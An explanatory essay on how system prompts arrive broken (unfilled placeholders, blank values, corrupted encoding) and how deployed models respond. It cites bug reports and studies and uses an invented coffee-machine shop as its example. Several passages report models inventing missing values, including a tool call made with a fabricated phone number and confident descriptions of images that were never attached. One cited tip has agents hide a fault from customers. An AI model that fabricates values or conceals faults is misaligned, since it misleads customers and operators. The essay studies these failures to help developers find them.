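# How language models respond to broken system prompts: unfilled placeholders, corrupted text and contradictory fragments

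## How system prompts are assembled and the ways they arrive broken

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a deployed language model receives before the user's first message. It usually covers the model's role, the limits on what it may do and the form its answers should take. Users rarely see it. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel, the model has already received about a page of text from the shop, giving the model's name, the shop's products and the promises the model may make. Software sends that text again with every request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), which examines a small coding assistant named Ark, gives an example of how a system prompt grows. Ark's first system prompt had 13 lines, and the current one has 33, more than the loop of code that runs the assistant.

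In many products, a program assembles the system prompt from stored parts for each conversation, and the program sometimes fails. The model may then receive the characters `{{company_name}}` where the company's name belongs, a name full of garbled letters, an old developer's note, or two rules that no one could follow at once. A compiler would stop at a malformed line, but a language model still produces an answer, so the fault can reach a customer without triggering an alert.

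The operator is the business or developer that deploys the model and writes its system prompt. Sometimes the operator is also the company that trained the model. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its Claude apps on its *System prompts* page, and notes there that other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other businesses use Claude with system prompts they write themselves. The operator is not always the only author. In August 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying a system prompt, and got the right answer. When he supplied the system prompt "speak french", the model gave the right date in French. Willison concluded that OpenAI seemed to be adding a hidden prompt of its own. If so, operators cannot see everything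 the model receives by reading their own prompts.

### From template to prompt

System prompts usually start as templates, which are fixed text with named slots that software fills in for each conversation. The marker for a slot is called a placeholder, and replacing placeholders with values is called rendering. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) shows a prompt from July 2024 with its slot still unfilled. It includes the sentence "The current date is {{currentDateTime}}" and uses the same slot again in the next sentence. A slot can also hold much more than a date. In Google Cloud's documentation, the instructions for a sample shopping assistant consist of one sentence about being helpful and one slot, `{{business_rules}}`, for everything else.

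An invented shop will serve as the example from here on. Café Orrin sells coffee machines online, and its support assistant runs on this template:

```
You are {{assistant_name}}, the support assistant for {{company_name}}.
Today's date is {{current_date}}.
You may approve refunds of up to {{refund_limit}} without asking a manager.
{{safety_policy}}
```

The five values come from different places. The assistant's name (Mina) and the company's name are on a settings page that someone filled in once. The date comes from the server's clock. Members get a higher refund limit, so the software looks up the limit in the customer's record. The safety policy is a block of text about scalding water and faulty wiring that the shop's lawyers maintain and several of the shop's assistants use.

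Real tools similarly store values in several places, and values can go missing from each for different reasons. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building assistants, keeps them in "state", which ADK's *State* page divides into separate compartments for the whole application, one user, one conversation and a single turn. The single-turn compartment empties as soon as the assistant has replied, so a refund limit stored there would appear in the prompt for the customer's first message but be missing for the second. Retell, a platform for telephone and chat agents, draws values from the agent's default settings, the request that starts the call and facts that a tool extracts while the customer talks. If the same name appears in more than one source, an order of precedence determines which value is used.

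In large products, the template itself is also assembled from pieces. OPENDEV, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), stores its instructions as separate sections, each with a priority number and some with a condition. At start-up the software tests the conditions, drops the sections that fail, sorts the rest, loads their text files, joins them and adds data about the machine it is running on. Google's Gemini CLI works similarly. Its prompt exists only as a set of functions and on-off switches until the software runs, so Mason (2026) wrote a separate program to obtain the text for *Arbiter*, an analysis of three coding agents' system prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code instead had a single 1,490-line document that different teams had evidently added to at different times. Mason complains that neither kind of prompt has the type checkers and test suites that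 programmers take for granted elsewhere. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) surveys four open-source agents whose methods of assembling prompts range from plain text conventions to templates to Python classes. Such systems tend to move away from joining raw text as they mature, although the most widely deployed ones still do it. The paper interprets this shift as a tacit admission that the practice is fragile.

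### The same template with one value missing

Suppose a customer without an account writes to Café Orrin. The software finds no customer record, so it passes the template renderer four values instead of five. The developer Katta, in *agentprompt-rs*, traces a real fault to this kind of shortcut in a profile lookup. The renderer copies the fixed text, fills in "Mina", "Café Orrin" and the date, and then reaches `{{refund_limit}}`, which has no value. The result depends on the tool and its settings.

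If a variable is missing, the code that fills in the system prompt may raise an error. The shop's server then sends no request, so the model never runs. The customer may see an apology the developers prepared, or a chat window that never answers. The failure is easy to see in the logs. The forum post *ADK State asking for async* reproduces an error that reads "Context variable not found: membership_tier".

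Or the renderer may print nothing in the slot and carry on, so that the model receives this:

```
You may approve refunds of up to  without asking a manager.
```

Or it may leave the placeholder where it was:

```
You may approve refunds of up to {{refund_limit}} without asking a manager.
```

Jinja, a widely used Python template engine also called Jinja2, can produce different results from the same template when it cannot find a name. Its *API* page lists several classes for handling this case. The default class prints an empty string, `StrictUndefined` raises an error on printing and almost any other operation, and `DebugUndefined` prints the placeholder back, including its braces.

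Other tools have different defaults. LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, has a *PromptTemplate* class that uses Python's "f-string" format by default. LangChain's troubleshooting page covers the error that occurs when a value is missing. Mustache is a simple template language with versions in many programming languages. Python also has a basic template class with two methods, one strict and one lenient. Telnyx, like Retell, is a platform for voice assistants.

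| Tool | Missing value by default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jinja | Blank | `StrictUndefined` gives an error, `DebugUndefined` the literal placeholder |
| LangChain, f-string format | Error | Supplying the value |
| Mustache, in Debian's manual | Blank | Usually configurable |
| Python's template class | Error with `substitute()` | `safe_substitute()` leaves the literal placeholder |
| ADK | Error | A question mark, as in `{refund_limit?}`, makes the value optional |
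| Retell | Literal placeholder | Passing an empty string gives a blank |
| Telnyx | Literal placeholder | Supplying the value |

Jinja's lenient default also hides typos. The blogger alexwlchan passed a value named `book_availability` to a template that asked for `book_availablity`. Jinja treated the misspelt name as an empty list and rendered the page without an error, so alexwlchan spent some time checking the data before spotting the missing letter. Strict mode would have reported the misspelt name immediately. Jinja's default also treats a missing value as false in conditions, so if Café Orrin's template wraps a paragraph in "if there is a refund limit" and the limit is missing, the whole paragraph is left out of the prompt.

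A literal placeholder can also reach the model when no value is missing, because template formats use braces differently. In the f-string format, single braces mark a slot and double braces print one ordinary brace, as LangChain's guide to its template formats explains. In Mustache and Jinja, double braces mark the slot. So if a developer pastes Café Orrin's template into a tool that expects f-strings, `{{refund_limit}}` becomes `{refund_limit}` in the finished prompt instead of the actual limit. The check for missing variables does not catch this, because the parser finds no variables in the template. In the opposite case, where a template includes a sample of JSON, a data format that is full of single braces, LangChain treats the sample as a variable and raises an error about a value nobody meant to supply. ADK's substitution function ignores braces whose contents could not be a variable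 name, so `{refund-limit}`, with a hyphen, would go to the model as typed.

LangChain also accepts Jinja2 templates, but the outcome with those is less certain. In LangChain 0.3's source code, the rendering function runs Jinja without strict mode, and the function that compares the supplied variables with the template only warns about mismatches. Unless another check stops the call first, the missing refund limit comes out blank.

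Katta argues that a missing value should cause an error by default in prompts, even if leaving a blank is right for documents. A person who gets a letter with a gap in it can see the gap, whereas a model with a gap in its prompt still answers, and nothing appears in any log. That seems right for the refund limit. It is much less convincing for a customer's first name, where an error would leave the customer without help because a greeting could not be personal. Retell instead advises setting default values and writing prompts that work with or without the variable. The two positions mostly stop conflicting if developers choose for each slot rather than for the whole template. ADK's question mark allows that, and so does a Mustache feature that prints substitute text only when a value is absent. Café Orrin could reasonably let a greeting go blank but refuse to start a conversation without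 a safety policy.

Even strict mode only catches names that the renderer cannot find. If the customer record exists but its refund field holds an empty string, the renderer leaves the amount blank without raising an error. If the field holds None, Python's marker for "no value", the prompt authorises refunds "of up to None". Jinja has a hook that can turn None into an empty string, but the sentence would then be missing its amount.

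### Six faults, and a taxonomy that lists some of them

Rendering accounts for only part of what goes wrong. Six faults recur often enough to need names:

| Fault | In Café Orrin's prompt | Closest entry in the taxonomy of Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled placeholder | "refunds of up to {{refund_limit}}" | None |
| Blank value | "refunds of up to None", or a gap | Missing relevant context |
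| Corrupted encoding | "CafÃ© Orrin" | None |
| Broken markup | A tag opens the safety policy and no tag closes it | Formatting/syntax errors |
| Leftover text | "TODO: check limit with legal", or last winter's returns rule | Irrelevant or noisy context |
| Contradictory fragments | The template allows refunds; the shared policy sends every refund to a manager | Conflicting instructions |

Corrupted encoding happens when software reads the bytes of a text with the wrong character table, so one accented letter turns into two strange ones. Contradictory fragments are separately written pieces of one prompt that the model cannot all obey. One would expect them when lawyers maintain one block and the support team maintains another.

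The right-hand column refers to the most systematic list of prompt problems so far, by Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025). *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* sorts 27 kinds of defect under six headings: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering. Tian, Wang and colleagues worked from research papers and the guidelines of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. They ran no experiments, so the effects they list for each defect summarize other people's findings and advice.

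Four of the six faults fit, at least loosely, under Tian and colleagues' headings. Broken markup fits best. Their example is a prompt that opens a block of code and never closes it, after which the model may read the remaining instructions as part of the code. They also cover conflicting instructions, but their example is a single request for a summary with extensive detail, which is very different from two departments writing instructions without coordinating. Leftover text falls under several headings. An old developer's note is noise, and last winter's returns rule is misleading or incorrect information. The cause is often what they call "hard-coded prompts", where someone corrects a rule in one file and misses the copy in another. A blank value counts as missing context, where they expect the model to fall back on general knowledge or guesswork. If the missing value was a limit, "underspecified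 constraints" fits equally well.

The taxonomy has no entry for unfilled placeholders or corrupted encoding, probably because it deals almost entirely with prompts that somebody wrote badly. In these two faults, the author wrote the prompt well and software damaged it on the way to the model. Tian and colleagues recommend replacing hard-coded prompts with templates that have dynamic content, but unfilled placeholders arise in such templates. They also recommend automatic tests, which would not necessarily catch the problem. A test normally supplies sample data for every slot, so it passes, and the live system then fails when a customer has no account.

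Tian and colleagues also define a defect differently, as a failure observed in a particular setting, with a given model and given standards for an acceptable answer. Under their definition, a stray `{{refund_limit}}` that a model handles gracefully is not a defect. The six faults above are properties of the text, regardless of what the model does with it, so how the model responds is a separate question.

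### Visible and silent faults

A reader could recognise a visible fault, such as the literal `{{refund_limit}}` or "CafÃ© Orrin", from the prompt's text alone. A silent fault leaves text that reads as normal, such as last winter's returns rule, where nothing in the sentence shows that it is out of date.

Whether a blank value leaves a visible error depends on where the slot stood. Without the refund limit, the phrase "refunds of up to without asking a manager" is ungrammatical, and an attentive reader will notice. The safety policy had its own line, so when that slot is blank, the prompt ends one line earlier and still reads correctly. The assistant then advises customers about leaking boilers without having received any safety rules. Mustache can also remove the refund rule without leaving a visible error. LangChain's guide describes sections, which are parts of a template that appear only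 if a given value exists. If a developer puts the refund sentence inside a section that depends on the limit, the whole sentence disappears when the limit is missing.

In the cases between these, a trace survives but proves little. One of the language models Mason used to read the prompt of OpenAI's Codex CLI found a heading, "Responsiveness", with nothing under it. The section's text may have been lost, or someone may have forgotten to delete the heading, and we can't tell which from the prompt. Mason did not record human judgments on individual findings like this one.

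Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, measured which placeholders real prompt templates contain. They started from a public collection of prompts in open-source projects, kept the English ones from recently active GitHub projects with at least five stars, and removed duplicates and very short texts, which left 2,163 templates. They classified the placeholders in 100 templates by hand and had GPT-4o classify the rest. About half the templates (50.9%) had a placeholder for the main material to work on, such as a document. Short settings such as a language or username appeared in 43.4%, the user's question in 24.5%, and background such as the chat history in 19.5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one template can have several kinds of placeholder.

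Café Orrin's name, date and refund limit are short settings, which tend to sit in the middle of a sentence, where a blank leaves a visible gap. A document or a policy more often stands alone and can go missing without leaving one. That last point is an inference from the categories, since Mao and colleagues did not study failed rendering. The sorting was right for 81% of a sample of 80 records, so small differences in the figures mean little. The collection also covers templates of every sort, and only 28.4% gave the model a role or identity, which suggests that many were never system prompts.

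The same study looked at the names developers give their placeholders. The most common was "question" (6.18%), followed by "text" (4.44%), while "input" accounted for 2.35%. Mao and colleagues object to "text" and "input" because they leave other developers unsure what to put there. Vague names also cause more trouble when rendering fails. From an unfilled `{{refund_limit}}`, a human or model can tell that a limit exists and that its value is missing, and a cautious reader could act on that, whereas an unfilled `{{text}}` shows only that something was supposed to be there.

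Default values can also hide missing data. In Retell, if the request that starts a call leaves out a variable, the agent's default fills the slot. This is harmless in a greeting, as in the documentation's example, which uses "Hello there" when the customer's name is missing. But suppose Café Orrin sets a default refund limit of $50, and the lookup fails for a customer whose real limit is $20. The prompt would give the wrong limit, and no one could tell from reading it because the text would be fluent and complete.

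So the settings that make a prompt look tidy often make its faults hardest to find. A strict renderer turns the missing refund limit into an error that a developer will see the same day. A lenient one that leaves the placeholder in the text risks an embarrassing reply. Katta's users got greetings addressed to a raw placeholder for two days, but someone eventually noticed, and a search for stray braces before sending would have caught the fault sooner. That search would miss a safety policy that rendered as an empty string, unless the check also listed the paragraphs that should be there.

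## Unfilled placeholders and blank values

In the most complete loss among the public reports, an agent received none of its instructions. An add-on for Drupal, which is software for running websites, lets site owners build AI agents and write instructions for each. While testing an agent that deals with a site's content types, the developer akhil babu, in *[agent_instructions] token not getting updated*, found that the model had received the literal text `[agent_instructions]` instead of those instructions. The add-on used Drupal's standard service to fill placeholders in the prompt, and that service recognises only names in the form `[name:value]`. This name had no colon, so the service did not replace it.

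The bug report includes the prompt from the agent's log but no wrong answer. The test question was how many content types the site had, and the rest of the prompt still reached the model, including a passage introducing the site's existing content types. The model may have answered correctly from that passage alone. If so, a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the fault.

### Model or platform

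Reports about voice agents are more striking because callers hear the fault, but it is often unclear whether a language model was involved. Some voice platforms speak a fixed first message that no language model has processed. In *inconsistent dynamic variable use in first message*, rival-black describes an agent on Vapi, a platform for telephone agents, that sometimes opened a call by saying `{{agent_name}}` instead of its name. The fault affected only the first message. rival-black suspected that the greeting began before an outside service had returned the name. Moving the name from the first message to the prompt fixed the problem, which fits that suspicion, but nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

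A blank can reach the caller in the same way. Another Vapi customer, in *AI assistant isn't picking up the customer's name in the first message*, passed a name to the platform with the call, but the agent still asked, "Hey, is this speaking?" ElevenLabs, a competing voice company, raises an error when a value is missing. A reply in the forum thread *Conversation Initiation Client Data Webhook n8n example* traces one such error to an automation tool that had wrapped the caller's name in an extra layer of data, where ElevenLabs did not look for it. All of these cases show how platforms handle missing values and provide almost no evidence about models.

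*Dynamic Variable Not Substituting in Whisper & Three-Way Debrief Messages* describes a restoration company's phone agent, built on Retell and running on GPT-4.1. The agent takes a caller's details, phones the manager on call and gives a short private briefing that should begin with the manager's name. The developer tried the briefing in two modes. When a model composed it from a prompt, the agent said "Oncall name" aloud. When the platform read out a fixed sentence, the agent skipped the name. The company's data source had returned the right name, along with a phone number that Retell used correctly to route the call, so the substitution failed on the platform's side both times. Since the placeholder was spoken only when a model composed the briefing, the model seems to have repeated it. We can't tell exactly what the model wrote, because speech software may drop braces and underscores.

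The largest report by number of calls is also the least clear. In *Agent reading voicemail prompt instructions verbatim instead of following them*, Mevlut told Retell that about 1,567 calls in three days had left voicemails containing raw instruction text, including an order to leave out recording disclaimers. The prompt contained a slot, `{{messageTemplate}}`, but Mevlut does not mention whether the platform had filled it. Retell's support replied by asking for attachments, and the thread does not establish a cause. A model might have read its instructions out as a script. It seems likelier that the platform began treating the prompt as a fixed sentence, because word-for-word repetition on call after call, starting on a particular day, is typical of an ordinary software fault. If so, no model was involved and any unfilled slot was irrelevant.

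Models can also produce placeholders that aren't in the prompt. In *Facing issue on the agent name during a call from the phone*, echoesfromthevoid99 describes a Retell agent that introduced itself as "your-name" on phone calls but as Alex in web tests. Support suspected a variable that only the web tests supplied, but the user had searched the prompt and found nothing like "your-name". In *AI replying with [Your Name]*, developers using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, describe replies that occasionally contained "[Your Name]" or "[Your Store Name]" even after they had told the model not to use placeholders.

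*Memory Variables {{placeholders}} Not Being Replaced in System Prompt* shows how a model responded to unfilled placeholders, because it includes both the final prompt and the model's reply. It describes a Vapi assistant, built on OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, that was meant to greet returning callers by name and mention how often they had talked. The call log shows `{{user_name}}` and `{{conversation_count}}` in the system message as literal text. The model, which was set to write its own opening line, produced a generic greeting with no name, count or braces. The developer's server returned the right values in a direct test, but the call record contained no trace of a request to it, so Vapi probably never fetched them.

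### Five responses to a missing value

Optimize Smart, an advice site for people who build voice agents, lists three things an agent can do when a placeholder stays in its prompt. It can read the variable's name aloud, invent a believable value, such as telling a caller that their balance is $150, or hesitate and repeat itself. The site doesn't say how often each happens, so the list reflects one practitioner's experience. The generic Vapi greeting is an example of a fourth response, silent omission, where the model leaves out whatever depended on the value and carries on. A model can also ask for the value.

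A model can also repeat a placeholder where the user won't hear it, such as in data it sends to a server. In *{{customer.number}} variable not recognized*, aqsafulara describes a Vapi agent that passed the caller's phone number to a company's server. Web tests have no phone number, so the prompt told the agent to ask for one if the number was null or unavailable. Instead of asking, the agent sent the server the literal string `{{customer.number}}`. The rule's wording may have contributed, because a slot that contains `{{customer.number}}` is not null, and a model that reads the rule literally has no reason to apply it.

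The table works the five responses through Café Orrin's template, with invented replies.

| Response | Assistant's name | Date | Refund limit | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | "Hi, I'm assistant name." | "Today is current date." | "I can refund up to refund limit." | "Please follow our safety_policy." |
| Inventing | "Hi, I'm Alex." | "It's 14 March", in December | "I can refund up to $100." | "Our policy lets you open the boiler after two minutes." |
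| Stalling | Greets the customer three times | A long reply about time zones | Keeps promising to check | General cautions and no answer |
| Silent omission | "Hi, how can I help?" | Delivery advice with no dates | Repair tips, no mention of refunds | Descaling steps, no burn warning |
| Asking | "What would you like to call me?" | "What's today's date?" | "How much can I refund you?" | "Do you have our safety rules?" |

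The harm each response can do depends on which value is missing. Leaving out the assistant's name is harmless, while leaving out the burn warning could put someone in hospital. Inventing a refund limit is more serious than the small untruth of inventing a name, because the shop must then honour or break a promise. Asking the customer works for the date, which they know and have no reason to lie about, but it works poorly for the refund limit, because they benefit from naming a high figure. The operator could answer honestly but isn't in the conversation.

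If the renderer prints nothing for a missing value, the model has no placeholder to repeat. With a blank safety policy, it also has nothing to ask about, so by far the most likely response is to leave out the missing information without mentioning it. A programming word such as "None" is worse than a blank in one respect, because it also has a meaning in English. "Refunds of up to None" could mean that the assistant may approve no refunds, or that there is no limit.

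Developers can write a fallback into the prompt for cases where the inserted text is no help. Bob Connacher, who supports car-audio dealers, describes one such case in *Bug Confirmed*. He was using MxChat, a WordPress chatbot plugin, with GPT-5.1. The plugin found the right answer to a question about Bluetooth pairing, with a similarity score of 94.62%, but failed to insert it into the prompt. The model instead received the label "Knowledge base context:" followed by a literal `{context}`. Its instructions were to use only the text below the label and to offer dealer support if that text was no help. The model followed them, beginning its reply "I don't have that specific information in my knowledge base", and invented nothing. The reply was accurate given the prompt it had received, but it made a rendering fault look like a gap in the shop's data, and Connacher replaced keys and checked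 the database settings before finding the cause.

Optimize Smart recommends a general rule in the prompt that the agent should treat a value as unavailable if it still contains double braces or looks like lowercase words joined by underscores. The agent should then deflect without mentioning the fault, which may be a problem in itself. If the time is missing, for example, the agent asks, "Could you remind me what time it is on your end?" The site offers no test results. The rule also misses blank values, as does a search for stray braces.

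A model can sometimes fill a slot correctly from the rest of the prompt. If `{{company_name}}` is left unfilled but the safety policy mentions Café Orrin's boilers, the model can take the name from there. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for grading AI agents, allows for this. Its instructions for judging requests with missing details list asking, sensible defaults and correct inference from context, and separately list invented values, unexplained assumptions and wrong inferences. A reply that contains the missing value is therefore not necessarily a fabrication, and a grader has to check whether the rest of the prompt supported it.

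### Why a placeholder can pass for content

No study cited here tests why a model would repeat `{{refund_limit}}` in a reply, so this explanation is an inference. Language models learn from text that includes many templates, such as form letters, contracts, code and email drafts with a bracketed name at the top. Placeholders in that text are usually intentional, and a good continuation often keeps them. For example, a developer who asks for a reusable welcome email wants `{{first_name}}` in the answer. The same characters in Café Orrin's prompt are a fault, but a model can't distinguish the two situations from the characters alone. The Gemini replies containing "[Your Name]" are consistent with this explanation, though they could have other causes.

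Invented values probably have a different source, the slot's name. A model can infer from a descriptive name what kind of value belongs there. From `{{refund_limit}}`, it can infer an amount of money in the range that shops commonly allow. So the descriptive names that Mao and colleagues prefer make a gap easier to recognise, but they also make it easier to produce a convincing guess. A model can infer much less from a vague name like `{{text}}`.

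### The date slot

The date is the hardest slot to get right, because a model with no date in its prompt can usually infer a plausible one from its training text. That date will probably be too early. Suppose a customer bought a machine from Café Orrin in June 2025 with a one-year guarantee and makes a claim in December 2026. A model that assumes it is early 2026 would accept the claim, even though the guarantee has expired.

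Developers can inherit this fault by copying a good prompt. An older copy of Anthropic's prompts page has the same `{{currentDateTime}}` sentence for Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as for Haiku 3. Anthropic's own apps fill in the date at the start of every conversation, but someone who pastes the text into their own product has to write code to do that. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic dates to April 2026, has the placeholder in a less conspicuous place, within an instruction to answer as a well-informed person in January 2026 would if talking to someone from `{{currentDateTime}}`. If the placeholder is unfilled, January 2026 is the only actual date in that sentence. A model could work out that the present must be later, but a less careful one might assume it is January 2026. No one has published a test of this.

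The same prompt can also work through one route and fail through another. Open WebUI, a program for running a chat interface on one's own server, fills most of its date and time placeholders for every request. Only the user's browser can fill the ones for time zone and language, so they stay as literal text in requests from other programs, automations and timers. A developer who tests in the browser would not see the fault. In *Agent does not know year even when variable is set*, Retell user skhandor put one placeholder inside another: `{{current_time_{{agent_timezone}}}}`. The outer placeholder can't be filled until the inner one supplies a time zone, and the testing page sent none. The date appeared after support added a default time zone.

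A wrong date in a reply does not prove that the slot was empty. Later in the same Retell thread, a caller correctly gave an appointment as Thursday, June 25, and the agent repeated it as Tuesday. According to Retell, the model had reused the weekday of the call, which means that its date slot was working. *[AI Employee] Cannot reliably detect current date from system prompt variables* describes a similar failure in NocoBase, a tool for building business software, where the model guessed the wrong weekday even though the correct date was visible in the finished prompt. An older Vapi report is therefore hard to classify. In *How to insert Current Date Into Prompt?*, sh.lim reported writing "today's date is {{date}}" and hearing the wrong date on the call. Support promised a fix, but the thread does not show whether the model received the unfilled placeholder or a wrong date.

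A correct date in a model's answer is weak evidence that the operator's date placeholder was filled. OpenAI appears to supply the date to GPT-5, as Willison's test suggested, so a broken placeholder could go unnoticed until the operator switched to another model. The reliable check is to read the finished prompt, as akhil babu did.

### Experiments on missing information

Nobody appears to have directly compared how a model responds to the same system prompt with a placeholder filled in, left unfilled or replaced by a blank value. The closest studies remove information from a document, a maths problem, a user's request or a question about an image. In most of them the missing information is central to the task, whereas in a system prompt it may be one detail among hundreds, and the user may never ask about it.

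Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether models can find deleted text. They gave 14 models original poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies missing about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked what had been removed. Scores were out of 100, and models lost points for missing a deletion or naming something that was still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2. When the researchers instead inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, three models scored about 99.5 at finding them.

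They then put the marker `<missing line>` wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underlines also helped, but less. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. For system prompts, this favours tools that leave the literal placeholder over tools that print a blank, at least if the aim is for the model to recognise the gap. The scores themselves don't carry over, because these models had the original text and were told to look for differences, and Café Orrin's assistant would have neither the original nor that instruction. The models tested are also all from 2025 or earlier.

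In tool use, too, explicit errors are easier to catch than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke the tools that six models were using. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong. A default refund limit that silently replaces the customer's real one resembles a plausible wrong value, and is probably even harder to catch because nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

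An unfilled slot resembles a maths question with an undefined variable. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues asked models to evaluate 50 formulas, such as ln(*a* + *b*), with no values for the letters. A model passed if it identified what was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it. OpenAI's o1 passed 78% of the time, GPT-4o 70%, DeepSeek-R1 6% and QwQ-32B 0%. The team also removed a necessary number from 582 school maths problems. On these, o1 passed 55.7% of the time, GPT-4o 46.9% and DeepSeek-R1 16.5%.

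The reasoning models in the study, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also seemed to stall. Fan and colleagues found that they often spotted the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 3,246 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the incomplete school problems and 1,226 on the complete ones. When it was asked only for the value of *a*, it thought for several minutes and answered 2. On a phone call, such a delay would sound like the hesitation Optimize Smart describes. These results may not apply to unfilled placeholders in current models, because a maths question requires an answer in a way that a stray placeholder does not, and several generations of models have appeared since the study.

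More recent work on tool-using agents shows that a model can recognise that a value is missing and still not ask for it. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, requests that lacked a value its tool required. The model identified the missing value in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one response, it concluded in its reasoning that it should ask for a phone number, then called the tool with "+1234567890". This is closer to the case of a missing refund limit than any maths problem is, because the model acts on the value it invents. After Lu and colleagues trained the model on paired situations, some with the value and some without, its score on a benchmark category for missing parameters rose from 37.9 to 48.8.

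In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) found higher rates of invention. They gave nine open models running on local hardware 174 requests for medical-imaging and biomedical tools, each missing a required value. Depending on the model and its settings, the agents invented the value in up to 62.1% of requests, and even the most accurate setting overall did so in 27.6%. Many of the remaining replies made no tool call, and some of those may have been questions to the user. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) also reports that models construct parameters when researchers remove details from a request. In all three studies, the missing information was left out of the user's message, so the user is there to supply it. The person who wrote a broken system prompt is absent from the conversation, so I expect invention to be at least as common there, if only because asking achieves less.

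Large commercial models also describe images that aren't there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others questions about pictures that they had not attached. On average, the models described details of the nonexistent picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind common in model testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. A missing image is like a blank value because the surrounding text implies content and nothing marks its absence. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 tells Claude that a prompt can imply an image when there isn't one and that it has to check. Models may well respond differently to empty text slots. Connacher's GPT-5.1 did not invent pairing instructions, but it had a visible `{context}` and a scripted line to fall back on.

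The most relevant experiment for a safety policy that renders as blank is in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested how models handle requirements missing from their prompts. The paper collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as planning trips, and gave models prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This rate was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest for rules that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%). Café Orrin's safety rules are mostly conditional too. For example, a warning about scalding water matters only when a customer is about to open the boiler.

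A model's default behavior can also disappear after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. An assistant with a blank safety policy could give sensible warnings for months, then stop when the operator moves to a newer model, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

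## Corrupted characters and broken markup

A value can also reach the prompt damaged. Suppose a customer's record at Café Orrin holds a refund limit of €50. The renderer finds the value and copies it in, but the model receives "You may approve refunds of up to â‚¬50 without asking a manager". Neither strict mode nor a search for stray braces would catch this.

### One amount in two character tables

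Computers store text as bytes, which programmers usually write as two-digit codes from 00 to FF. A character encoding is a table that links bytes to characters. UTF-8, the encoding of nearly every web page, uses one byte for digits, unaccented English letters and basic punctuation, and two to four bytes for anything else. Windows-1252, an older encoding that some Windows programs still use by default, has one byte for every character. If one program saves "€50" in UTF-8 and another reads it as Windows-1252, the three bytes of the euro sign turn into three characters:

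| Byte | E2 | 82 | AC | 35 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as UTF-8 | € (part 1) | € (part 2) | € (part 3) | 5 | 0 |
| Read as Windows-1252 | â | ‚ | ¬ | 5 | 0 |

The digits survive because both tables give them the same bytes. The shop's name is garbled in the same way as the euro sign. UTF-8 stores "é" as C3 A9, which Windows-1252 reads as "Ã©". If a program saves those two characters as UTF-8 and another program reads them as Windows-1252 again, they become "ÃƒÂ©".

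This damage follows a fixed rule, so a program can reverse it. To repair "â‚¬50", the program looks up each character in the Windows-1252 table, writes out the bytes (E2 82 AC 35 30) and reads them as UTF-8, which gives "€50". "ÃƒÂ©" needs two rounds to become "é". The repair fails if other software has altered the garbled text. For example, "à" turns into "Ã" and a non-breaking space, and a clean-up step that swaps unusual spaces for ordinary ones destroys one of the letter's two bytes.

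The opposite mistake, reading Windows-1252 text as UTF-8, can destroy a character at once. In Windows-1252 the euro sign is the single byte 80. No UTF-8 character can start with that byte, so a program expecting UTF-8 usually replaces it with �, and a refund limit of "€50" becomes "�50". The same happens to "£50", because the pound sign is the byte A3, which can't start a UTF-8 character either. A model could guess that "Caf� Orrin" is "Café Orrin", since hardly any other letter fits. It might infer the currency of the refund limit from prices elsewhere in the prompt, but without them "�50" could mean euros or pounds.

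### How invalid bytes enter and leave a system

*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists three options for software that encounters bytes it can't interpret: print a replacement character, stop with an error, or drop the bytes and carry on. Whichever it does, the resulting text no longer contains the original information.

Dropping invalid bytes is the most dangerous option for a system prompt, because the text that remains can look normal. If a rule allowing a repair credit of "€50–100" is saved in Windows-1252, the euro sign and the dash are both invalid as UTF-8, and a program that drops them leaves "50100". The Unicode standard, which Firestone and colleagues quote, strongly discourages silent dropping because the joined text can take on a new meaning. A decoder can also lose the character after a bad byte if it treats both as one broken character. WHATWG's Encoding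 Standard for the web therefore requires decoders to keep an ordinary character that follows an illegal byte. Losing a closing quotation mark, for example, would leave a quoted passage unclosed.

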